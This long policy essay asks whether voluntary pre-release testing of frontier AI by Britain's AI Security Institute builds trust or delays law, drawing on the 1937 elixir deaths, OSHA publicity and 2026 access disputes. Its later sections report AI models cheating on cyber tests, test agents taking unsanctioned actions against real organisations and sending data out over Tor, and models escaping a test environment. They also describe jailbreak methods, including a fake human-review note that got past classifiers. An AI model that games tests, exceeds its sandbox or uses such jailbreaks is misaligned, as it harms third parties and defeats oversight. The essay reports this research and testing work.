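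2. A dramatic series of events alarms people, who are also confident that somebody can fix the problem soon.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. They get discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over.
5. The problem drifts in and out of the news, but the agencies and programmes that politicians created at the height of the alarm almost always survive.

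If Downs is right about the last stage, a few months of attention can have lasting effects. The AI Security Institute is consistent with this, since Britain set it up during the excitement of 2023 and it is still testing models. Downs's own example, the Office of Economic Opportunity, offers weaker support. It had run much of President Johnson's War on Poverty, but the Nixon administration began to dismantle it the year after Downs wrote, and only some of its programmes continued in other departments.

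*After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland's study of the events that start public alarm, defines a focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a warning of greater harm. It affects a particular place or group, and policymakers and the public learn of it at practically the same time. That timing matters for testing because it prevents a company and its overseers from settling the problem between themselves. They normally can, since they know about a problem long before anyone else does.

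People also have to be ready to use the event to push for new policy. Birkland found much less organised pressure for new policy after hurricanes than after oil spills, where environmental groups already had demands prepared. Congress had been arguing about oil spill liability for more than a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

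### Why companies win when nobody is watching

In *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper compared the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. The rules differed widely, but in each country they were the ones that the managers of large firms preferred. Culpepper concluded that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience means how important an issue is to the average voter compared with other issues. When salience is low, in what Culpepper calls "quiet politics", managers can rely on lobbying, on politicians' and journalists' deference to their expertise, and on seats on the committees that draft the rules.

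The review *Quiet politics* (2011) recounts one of Culpepper's examples, a 1997 Dutch committee that was supposed to write a voluntary code of good corporate governance. A former chief executive chaired it, and the unions had no seat. Companies essentially ignored its forty recommendations, so scholars of corporate finance cite it as a failure of self-regulation. But Culpepper points out that the managers kept their defences against takeovers, which was what they most wanted.

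AI now gets a lot of public attention, but much of AI testing still gets little. In Kempf's interview *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy* (2026), Culpepper describes a survey in which Americans strongly disliked the building of data centres. A politician could respond to that anger by restricting data centres without ever mentioning how many days testers get with an unreleased model. Few voters have heard of the memoranda that set such terms, and the renegotiated American ones are secret. On Culpepper's theory, developers should have the most influence over these details, even while AI is in the news every day.

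Scandals can draw public attention to an issue that had received little. *Banklash*, by Culpepper, Jung and Lee, reports survey experiments in six countries in which reading news coverage of bank scandals made people want more financial regulation. In Grossmann's interview *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy* (2026), Culpepper and his co-author Taeku Lee describe how a scandal affected the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US banking law. Goldman Sachs had answered a Senate subpoena with about two million emails, apparently expecting nobody to read them all. Senator Carl Levin's staff did, and found employees disparaging investments that the bank was selling to its clients. Republicans had been blocking the bill and still disliked it after the hearings, but they did not want to defend Goldman Sachs on television, and their opposition collapsed within days.

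The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX did not have a similar effect. Americans of both parties agreed that its founder had committed fraud, but left-leaning media blamed a lack of regulation while right-leaning media blamed one man's dishonesty, so no common demand emerged. Lee concedes that the average effect of all scandals on policy might be small. The theory is therefore better at explaining how reform becomes possible than at predicting which scandal will cause it.

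### The deaths of 1937

In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide. Doctors had been safely using tablets and powder of the drug against streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance. The law did not require a safety test, and nobody tested whether the mixture was poisonous, though medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys. In September the company began selling the mixture as Elixir Sulfanilamide, and it sent out 633 shipments.

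*Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes what followed. On 11 October, doctors in Tulsa told the American Medical Association that patients had died. The association's laboratory identified the poison, and the association warned the public through newspapers and radio. It was a private body without legal power over the company, but it could test a product already on sale and publish the result. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator, heard about the deaths from a doctor in New York three days after the association did. By then Massengill had sent telegrams asking for the elixir back, without mentioning that it could kill. The company sent a stronger warning only when the FDA insisted.

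Nearly all of the FDA's 239 field inspectors and chemists joined the search. They went through thousands of order slips and tracked down 200 salesmen, one of whom talked only after Texas authorities jailed him. Some prescriptions identified the patient only by a note such as "Betty Jane, 9 months old". The searchers recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The elixir killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

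The FDA had a weak legal basis for seizing the rest. Selling an untested poison as medicine was legal, but the agency could charge Massengill with misbranding because "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, and it contained none. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no authority to seize it. The firm's owner regretted the deaths but said, "I do not feel that there was any responsibility on our part."

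### What officials had already drafted

President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the first deaths. Attributing the law to the deaths fits what *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) calls a "tragedy narrative", in which a dramatic event shows what can go wrong in an unregulated market, the public protests, and politicians respond. This narrative is an alternative to capture theory as an account of where regulation comes from, but it leaves out what officials were doing before the event.

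In this case they had been trying to replace the 1906 drug law for years. FDA's *Part II*, from the agency's own history, lists what it had wanted since Roosevelt's election:

- quality and identity standards for food
- a ban on false claims about what drugs could treat
- authority over cosmetics and medical devices
- a clear right to inspect factories
- control of advertising

A bill had been before Congress for most of five years. By 1937, Ballentine writes, its supporters and opponents had settled most of their arguments, but the bill was stuck. The deaths probably sped up this part of the law but did little to shape it. Officials still didn't get everything they had asked for, since Congress gave control of advertising to the Federal Trade Commission instead.

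The deaths had a greater effect on the rules for new drugs. Congress added a section requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives* traces the redrafting to an official report that presented the deaths as avoidable and included a letter from a bereaved mother. The new section is the closest thing in the act to pre-deployment testing, and it is the best evidence that a tragedy can change what a law contains as well as when it passes.

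Even so, Congress could have responded to the tragedy by only banning diethylene glycol in medicines or tightening the rules on labels. Officials instead argued that the government should check new drugs before sale, and they had an obvious interest in that outcome. Reason's *The conquering bureaucracy*, a review of Carpenter's later history of the FDA, emphasises how its officials exploited opportunities to extend their influence. Ballentine worked for the FDA and wrote for its magazine, so her account favours the agency, but the loophole over the word "elixir" supports the agency's case for a better law.

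### What one press release was worth

Historical cases like this one are hard to generalise from, because people remember the disasters that led to laws. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied something closer to an experiment. In 2009 OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, began a national policy of sending local newspapers and trade publications press releases about employers whose penalties reached a cut-off of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region.

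A firm with a penalty just above the cut-off is probably much like one with a penalty just below it. OSHA had not announced the policy, as Johnson explained in a later presentation, so which of these firms received publicity was almost random. He could then compare what inspectors later found at the neighbors of each group in the same industry.

OSHA did not apply the rule strictly. Crossing the cut-off raised the chance of a press release by only about 24 percentage points. Over the next three years, inspectors found on average 0.40 fewer violations per inspection at firms within five kilometres of an employer just above the cut-off. Attributing the whole difference to the extra press releases gives the effect of one release:

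0.40 / 0.24 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations per inspection.

Inspections in the comparison group found 2.3 violations on average, so this is a fall of about 73 percent. Within 50 kilometres, the average fall was about 30 percent. Johnson added up the improvement across all these firms and estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to match the effect of one press release.

The 95 percent confidence interval for the 73 percent reduction, calculated from the standard errors in Johnson's appendix, runs from roughly a fifth to more than 100 percent, and a reduction above 100 percent is impossible. The direction of the effect is much better established than its size. The reduction was about as large in the third year as in the first six months, although Edwin Foulke, a former head of OSHA, doubted in Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'* that publicity about one large fine would have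 a long-term effect.

Publicity worked only where somebody could act on it. Johnson found a large effect in more unionised areas and practically none in areas with few unionised workplaces, probably because unions used the bad news to demand safer conditions. Customers can also apply pressure. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, a flavouring manufacturer lost Starbucks as a customer a week after OSHA issued a press release about it. In AI, large business customers, insurers or the developers' own engineers might similarly make demands after a critical test report.

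There are two reasons not to expect the same results from a testing body. First, OSHA was publicising penalties it had the legal power to impose, so the study shows what publicity adds to enforcement, not whether publicity can replace enforcement. Second, a single press release had the effect of so many inspections because it reached many similar workplaces, whereas only a handful of frontier developers could be deterred by publicity about another.

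Publicity does not always work, even when the government persists. Since 2011, the US Department of Education has published lists of the colleges with the steepest price rises, but AERA's *Does the Federal Government's "Naming and Shaming" of Colleges* (2020) reports that appearing on them changed neither prices nor students' enrolment decisions. A government can also stop publishing. OSHA stopped posting press releases in January 2025, as Humber noted in *When OSHA stops talking, workers pay the price*. By the summer of 2026, OSHA was again naming employers it had cited on its *News Releases* page.

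### Laws made after a disaster

Relying on public pressure means accepting laws written in haste and anger. *Policy Shock* (2017), edited by Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear and colleagues, compared how governments responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. The responses ranged from major reorganisation to very little, and depended partly on how people explained the crisis. A quick explanation may be wrong, or may fit only the latest disaster. If a chatbot helped someone make a poison, for instance, legislators might require tests of whether chatbots help people make that poison, but neglect cyber attacks.

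Culpepper largely concedes the point. He told Kempf that governments will almost inevitably over-regulate at such moments and later remove the rules that turn out badly. He thinks holding out for ideal policy has its own drawback, because the side with the most money gets to decide what counts as ideal. Kempf objected that governments often leave bad rules in place and add new ones on top. Culpepper replied that this is mainly a problem with rules that restrain the government, such as housing rules that let local groups block new building, and not with most rules that restrain companies. Even if he is right, it would be better to make fewer bad rules in the first place.

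The 1938 act suggests how, because its drafters required evidence of safety for new drugs in general, not just for the solvent that had killed people. That requirement helped keep thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe, off the American market in the early 1960s. The thalidomide disaster then revived another stalled bill, and in 1962 Congress required companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe. Proof of effectiveness would not have prevented the birth defects, but reformers had wanted the requirement for other reasons and had it ready. Preparation can therefore produce a sounder law than one written only in response to the disaster, though it also lets officials and campaigners add measures that have little to do with the disaster.

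For AI, preparation would mean having a draft law, a sponsor and some agreed facts before anything goes wrong. *Policy Shock* also discusses standing bodies that investigate crises, like the boards that investigate plane crashes, so that politicians do not have to rely on the first plausible explanation. Testing bodies could do some of this work now. Their years of friendly dealings with developers would then help in drafting a good law, even if those dealings did nothing to bring it about.

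Preparation does less to protect oversight once public attention fades. In 2018, eight years after passing Dodd-Frank, Congress loosened it and exempted a group of smaller banks from some of its requirements. One of those banks was Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023. An agency with its own budget and legal duties is harder to undo than a promise, but companies keep lobbying after the public has moved on.

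Some harms never attract attention. When the FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, called for a new law in 1937, he listed other drugs that had been killing or blinding people for years, including a treatment that damaged the liver. Those victims were scattered, and Congress had not acted. The elixir's victims had all taken the same product, and they died within weeks. Culpepper and Lee found that stories about individual victims moved opinion little more than a plain account of what a company had done, so campaigners may not need a sympathetic victim, but they do need an identifiable wrong. If chatbots slowly made millions of people slightly worse informed, it would be hard to say who had done what to whom.

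A sudden disaster could also be too large to learn from. The FDA recovered nearly all of the elixir because it was in bottles, but nobody could recover a stolen model that was copying itself between computers or an engineered virus that was already spreading.

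## Whether voluntary access lasts, and whether it delays law

If building trust first works, developers should keep sharing their models. People who want cooperation backed by law expect companies to stop giving access once it becomes inconvenient. Britain has relied on voluntary access for three years, long enough to check these predictions. But the most serious interruption so far began with a White House request, not a company's reluctance.

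### What developers delivered after Bletchley

By May 2024, Politico had reported that the AI Safety Institute could not get some developers' models for testing before release. According to Computer Weekly, this caused concern on the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. But the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, confirmed that month that it had tested a frontier model before release. Both accounts could be true, since one early test does not show that every developer was taking part. Without a list of the models the institute had asked for, outsiders could not tell how often companies had refused.

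The dispute was partly about what companies had promised. In a statement carried by Wired-Gov, the committee's chair, Greg Clark, said Bletchley had produced "an agreement that developers would submit new models". The text that companies endorsed had no such clause, so a developer could withhold a model without breaking its word. Clark wanted the next government to name any developer that did not submit its models. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, the committee feared that an institute that could not compel developers to submit unreleased models would have trouble getting them in future.

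In January 2026 Narayan was still declining to tell Parliament which companies gave early access, although naming companies would have been an easy penalty that needed no new law.

Ministers have preferred to give the total number of models tested. In November 2025 Baroness Lloyd told the House of Lords that the institute had tested more than 30 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025), and Narayan gave the same figure in April 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence: Safety*). Neither this figure nor the earlier total of 16 shows how many tests took place before release, so what happened with particular models is more informative.

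### Access to Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos but kept it from the public, because it feared that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The Star reported that the AI Security Institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. The institute released its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. Around the same time, its staff found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network in much less than the 20 hours a skilled human hacker would usually need.

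Anthropic's decision to share Mythos, its most sensitive model, with one foreign government body is probably the best single piece of evidence for building trust first. That body had spent nearly three years hiring people who could test the model. Anthropic had not put Mythos on sale in Britain, so a law that applied only to products on the British market would not have covered it.

Still, Anthropic had little to fear from the result. It had already said publicly that Mythos was dangerous, and a government tester who agreed would make its caution look justified. A better test of voluntary access would involve a model that the company was about to sell and a finding that might delay the launch.

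### The White House request of September 2026

The US government had begun to take control of access well before September. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes an executive order that the White House published ten days before the export controls of 12 June. Under the order, the US government would get a "voluntary" preview of certain models before any other "trusted partner", and a classified threshold would determine which models were covered.

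The June controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shut out even cyber defenders in partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. British testers could work with Mythos 5 after the department lifted the controls, and eWeek describes tests they ran in late July.

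On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a version with relaxed safeguards, to approved partners in Project Glasswing, a group of organisations it had assembled after launching the original Mythos. The AI Security Institute did not receive the model. The Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations received it, and that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among US developers, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

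The Financial Times also described this as the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, which is hard to reconcile with Politico's 2024 reports. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* makes the narrower claim that it was the first time for an Anthropic model.

An explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and that a senior official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners. The official also gave the companies' nationality as a reason,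 and said the White House had followed the same policy with "every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic declined to comment, but it had said in its announcement of Mythos 5.1 that it was working with the US government to widen access.

The official's claim about "every new frontier model" is doubtful, or at least incomplete. *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026) notes that Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, said in September that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. American testers may have finished with Astra early enough for the British to test it too. Or the policy may have been newer, or less consistent, than the official suggested.

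The request also came just after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all on 22 September. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, understood the request to cover these models too. If so, the institute could still use them as an ordinary customer, but it had lost the chance to find problems before the public did.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the institute could again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Narayan lobbied behind the scenes. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report ran in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

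*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1, the gap was 40 days, compared with the six days the institute took to report on the original Mythos. It is unclear whether the institute received Mythos 5.1 after the reversal, or whether American testers still go first. If they do, British testers have kept their access but lost time, and the lost time matters most when a company is in a hurry to launch.

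Anthropic's behaviour bears most on trust. Most reports say the White House sent it a request, although Butcher calls it an order. Anthropic had worked with the institute since at least 2024 and had given it Mythos in April, yet it held back Mythos 5.1. Its repeated dealings with British officials gave it a reason to keep them happy, but it also dealt repeatedly with the White House, which had forced it to withdraw two products in June.

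### Whether a British law would have helped

Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute would need legislation to compel companies to share models. Even so, legislation might not have kept access open in September.

If Britain had required developers to let the institute test a model before selling it there, the law would probably have made a difference for Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol. A company with a legal duty to one government and only a request from another has a good reason to turn down the request. Under a British law, the company might have delayed its launch there instead of allowing the test, which would have been bad for customers but would have left nobody in Britain using an untested model.

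Mythos 5.1 is a harder case, because Anthropic initially offered it only to American organisations. A law tied to sales in Britain would not have applied. To cover it, Parliament would have had to claim authority over products that a foreign company was not selling there, perhaps because the company sold other models in Britain. Anthropic might well have challenged such a law.

Even a broad British law would probably not have secured access under the June controls. Parliament cannot give an American company permission to break American export law. If Washington forbade access that British law required, the company would have to break one country's law or stay out of the British market. The White House could also have turned its September request into an order if British law had prevented the company from complying voluntarily. A British statute would therefore have made it more awkward for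 Washington to interrupt access, but would not have ruled it out.

An agreement between the British and American governments might do more. Their institutes tested two models jointly in 2024. If they did this routinely, the White House would have less reason to make the British wait. But a government can abandon such an agreement, as the September request shows. According to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’*, MPs concluded more generally that Britain was taking a risk by relying on allies for critical technology and needed more capability of its own.

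Diplomacy seems to have restored access. If the Telegraph was right about Narayan's lobbying, British ministers had some influence in Washington, possibly because American officials valued the institute's work. But nobody has published the White House's reasons, and it might instead have finished its own reviews and no longer needed the delay.

### What the EU obtained with legal powers

The European Union is not yet a very good comparison. Anthropic had given ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos 5 by 10 September, after discussions with the European Commission, according to *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026). ENISA already had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and had also received GPT-6 Astra.

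| Model | AI Security Institute | ENISA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | Received it in April for safety testing | Not among the recipients in April |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Had only interim results because testing time was short | Had access by 10 September |
| GPT-6 Astra | Tested it before release | Had access by 10 September |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Did not receive it before release | Received the older Mythos 5 instead |

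The institute did better on most of this list without any legal powers. However, the Commission could not use its enforcement powers until 2 August, so the earlier cases don't show whether those powers work. ENISA is also separate from the AI Office and is mainly concerned with defending networks. A company may be more willing to share a model with defenders than with officials who could fine it.

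Neither body received Mythos 5.1 at launch, although one of them belonged to a system that had legal powers by then. This suggests that powers alone do not secure access to the newest model, but the evidence is weak because the Commission had so far sent requests for information, a much milder step than formally demanding a model under Article 92. The threat of a demand may have helped the talks progress, or Anthropic may have wanted European networks to be ready for attacks. A Commission demand for a model that Washington wanted to hold back would be a clearer test.

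### How Britain's promised law slipped

Voluntary access might also affect whether governments pass a law at all. Critics worry that ministers who can point to a respected testing institute will be in no hurry to legislate. Britain is the obvious case to examine, because its government promised a law when its testing institute was already operating.

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models. SCL reported that the new government, in its reply to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, agreed that Britain needed AI-specific legislation and promised to consult on it "shortly". The Tony Blair Institute recommended a narrow bill that would build on developers' existing voluntary commitments. At that stage, people in the debate were treating the voluntary deals as a starting point for legislation.

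A year later the government's answers had changed. When asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Under this approach, health regulators oversee AI in hospitals, financial regulators oversee AI in banks, and so on. This is reasonable for most AI, but it does not deal with a model that could help someone build a weapon, which would be dangerous before any hospital or bank had bought it.

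In May 2026 an MP asked what the government would do to move beyond voluntary commitments. According to Westminster Brief, the minister cited existing rules that apply where AI is used, new powers over illegal content from chatbots, and the institute's work. None of these would require a developer to hand over an unreleased model.

Andy Burnham became prime minister in late July. He and Narayan talked more about the dangers of frontier AI, but in October *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government that could not agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should cover. Narayan announced changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 12 October. The changes concerned the reporting of AI-related security breaches by companies that run critical infrastructure, which are largely separate from the companies that train the models.

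On 29 November the institute's directors briefed Burnham on the growing risks in a four-page letter, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham had it published the next day, when he warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham proposed to chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency. The institute would publish proposals for international standards. The Budget had added £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences and the protection of public services. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

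This was a serious response, but it included no frontier AI bill. A private warning from trusted experts had reached the top of government within a day and become public almost as quickly. This is evidence that a testing body can inform ministers, but not yet that they will then legislate.

Parliament has also had some difficulty learning from the institute. On 7 September the chair of the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that a meeting requested almost two months earlier had been confirmed only that week. The date offered fell in a recess, when members would be away. Such delays matter because testing experience can improve a law only if the people writing it hear about it, though this one may have been just poor administration during a busy summer.

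### The American bills

In August 2026 US senators were pressing for a more active policy. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026) referred to OpenAI models that had escaped a testing environment and broken into another organisation's network. The senators also questioned the secrecy and process behind the June order imposing controls on Anthropic.

Campaigners still wanted binding rules after the voluntary deals. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and others called for standards that the government would set and enforce. They described the companies' recent commitments as a step forward, but said they would "reach only as far as tech companies will allow". They wanted mandatory independent audits and asked Congress not to replace strong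 state laws with weaker federal ones.

Opponents blocked an AI safety-review bill in the Senate on 29 September, the day the White House announced its voluntary accord with six companies. The timing is consistent with voluntary deals delaying legislation, since a senator could cite the accord as a reason to vote no. But an administration that disliked binding rules would have had reason to oppose the bill and promote the accord anyway. Showing that the accord affected the outcome would require finding senators who changed their minds because of it.

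Companies propose legislation as well as oppose it. In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill under discussion. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

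A developer can support regulation in public and still prefer a mild version. Anthropic may believe that a modest law is the only kind Congress will pass, or it may want to prevent a stricter one. Either way, the legislative text a company is willing to draft is much better evidence of its position than its general support for regulation.

### Why the laws are late

Satisfaction with voluntary access is a plausible explanation for the delay to an AI law in Britain. When MPs and peers asked about a law, ministers repeatedly cited the institute's work. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, the government described building expertise first and then regulating quickly where things go wrong, and it doubted that "static" regulation would suit AI. But the institute was already testing models in 2024, when the government promised a law. Something else must have changed between then and July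 2025, unless ministers only gradually came to see the voluntary system as good enough.

The loss of access in September 2026 was a rough test of whether good access had been delaying legislation. If it had, losing it should have made ministers keener to legislate. Narayan did say in October that frontier developers could not be left to regulate themselves, but his solution to the missing models was to lobby Washington, and no access law followed. This is weak evidence, since the 17 days without access were hardly long enough to draft a bill, and the return of access may have eased concerns.

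There is less public evidence about lobbying. In a letter published after the OpenAI incident, a UK parliamentary committee asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and raised concerns about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, who had accepted a global lobbying role. Ministers had begun to avoid the subject of a law well before Clifford's appointment to the lobbying role, so it cannot explain why they did. Earlier lobbying might, but showing that would require evidence of what companies asked for and what officials changed.

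Competition with other countries is more consistent with what happened at the end of 2026. The business secretary objected that a testing law could lead Britain to lose access to American and Chinese models, and President Trump has argued that American developers should largely regulate themselves. The business secretary's objection is evidence of the reason ministers wanted to give publicly, but they might have given the same reason if their real ones were harder to defend.

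Political turnover explains less of the delay than it might seem to, because the promised bill had already failed to appear during two years under Keir Starmer. Starmer was still prime minister in May 2026, and Burnham took office only in the week of 23 July, according to Cavanaugh and Singer (2026). The new government may then have needed time to settle its policy.

Different evidence would help to separate these explanations:

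| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with voluntary deals | Internal advice that good access made a law unnecessary | Continued delay after a long loss of access |
| Lobbying | Drafts of the bill that became weaker after meetings with companies | Similar delay on parts of the bill that companies supported |
| Competition with other countries | A British bill soon after the US passes a similar law | Continued delay while the EU enforces its law and still gets the leading models |
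| Political turnover | Work that stops with a change of ministers and then resumes | No progress under ministers who stay in their jobs |

The explanations can also reinforce each other. The more a government values its voluntary access, the more it has to lose if a company or the White House reacts badly to a new law, so voluntary access could delay legislation even when ministers think the arrangement is fragile. This seems the most likely role of voluntary access in Britain, where Narayan called access "very tenuous" but still defended the system that produced it.

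Voluntary deals have not always prevented law elsewhere. The EU endorsed the Bletchley testing statement and adopted the AI Act the following year, although it had been working on the Act since 2021 and would probably have finished it anyway. The Biden administration negotiated voluntary testing while its executive order required developers to report their results. Britain differs because it had the voluntary system first and had to decide whether to risk it by legislating. Ministers could help explain that decision in their reply to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee by saying why they set aside the 2024 plan.

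## Whether closeness changes what AI testers find and publish

Early access to a model is useful only if testers find something and the right people hear about it. People who want to build trust first expect testers who are close to a company to find more, while people who want distance expect those testers to withhold more of what they find. Both could be right, since closeness might help testers find a weakness but make them slower to publish it.

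### What the 2025 tests found

The most detailed accounts of close cooperation come from the companies. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how UK AISI spent months attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to answer almost any forbidden request. OpenAI gave them helpful-only models, prototypes of its safeguards, its internal rules on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations for danger. It also turned off some protections so that AISI could attack the others separately, and stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts.

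The work began in May 2025, and the two teams met about once a week. During this period OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf, in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI changed the product in response to some and retrained its classifiers, the programs that flag dangerous messages, in response to others. According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards had become much stronger. By the end, anyone developing a universal jailbreak would have set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed.

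CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Its staff first thought other protections would stop attackers from using them. Then they combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, which takes control of an AI agent by feeding it malicious instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, but it carried out these attacks on the released system, so customers were probably already using a product with both flaws.

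Anthropic published its account on 12 September, the same day as OpenAI. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists five kinds of weakness that the two bodies found in Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that guard Anthropic's Claude models. Testers could get past an early version by adding a false note that a human had reviewed the conversation. Another attack disguised harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic redesigned the safeguards instead of patching them. The testers had access to models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, a list of known weaknesses, and live scores from the classifiers. At the busiest times, they were in touch with the company every day.

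Neither company said how many weaknesses it fixed before release. Anthropic's testers found some weaknesses before deployment and others after. The company was still using the testers' latest jailbreak to improve its safeguards when it published.

This is good evidence that deep access helps testers find more, but weaker evidence about closeness itself. A law could make a company hand over an unprotected model and its design documents, and the EU's access powers probably go that far. It would be harder to make a company's engineers build new test versions in response to recent findings, as OpenAI's did for AISI.

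Working closely with a developer can also narrow what testers look for. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had written in 2024 that outside testers' legitimacy depends partly on choosing independently which risks to evaluate. In the biological tests, however, it used OpenAI's own definition of misuse, so it might have missed a danger that OpenAI's policies had overlooked.

There is also no independent account of the results. CAISI (2025) and the AI Security Institute each published a short notice about the work and referred readers to the companies' posts for details. The companies chose which weaknesses to describe, and mostly described ones they had dealt with. Developers also want the results of this kind of test.

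### What AISI published about American models

By 2026 AISI was publishing more of its results itself. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was the first model to finish AISI's simulated 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on a second simulation, built around industrial control systems. AISI cautioned that nobody was defending these networks, so it could not say whether Mythos could break into a well-defended one.

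These findings suited Anthropic. Epoch AI recounts that sceptics had accused the company of exaggerating the model's abilities. If anything, the April results understated the danger. The AI Security Institute later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed both simulations.

AISI's results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were more awkward. AISI researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, The Decoder reported. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version. AISI made this public even though GPT-5.5 was already in ChatGPT. The results were somewhat awkward for Anthropic too, because a publicly available model had come close to the one it was holding back as too dangerous.

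In July AISI reported that all five frontier models had tried to cheat in another set of cyber tests, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). AISI had run 475 tests on each model. The result was embarrassing for every developer involved, which probably made it easier to publish than a finding about only one of them.

### The July 2026 cyber tests

A week later AISI had a much more serious result, most of which concerned one company. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which AI agents, using seven different models, tried to break into simulated networks. AISI had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and had turned off the developers' cyber classifiers. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and ended all the runs within an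 hour. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

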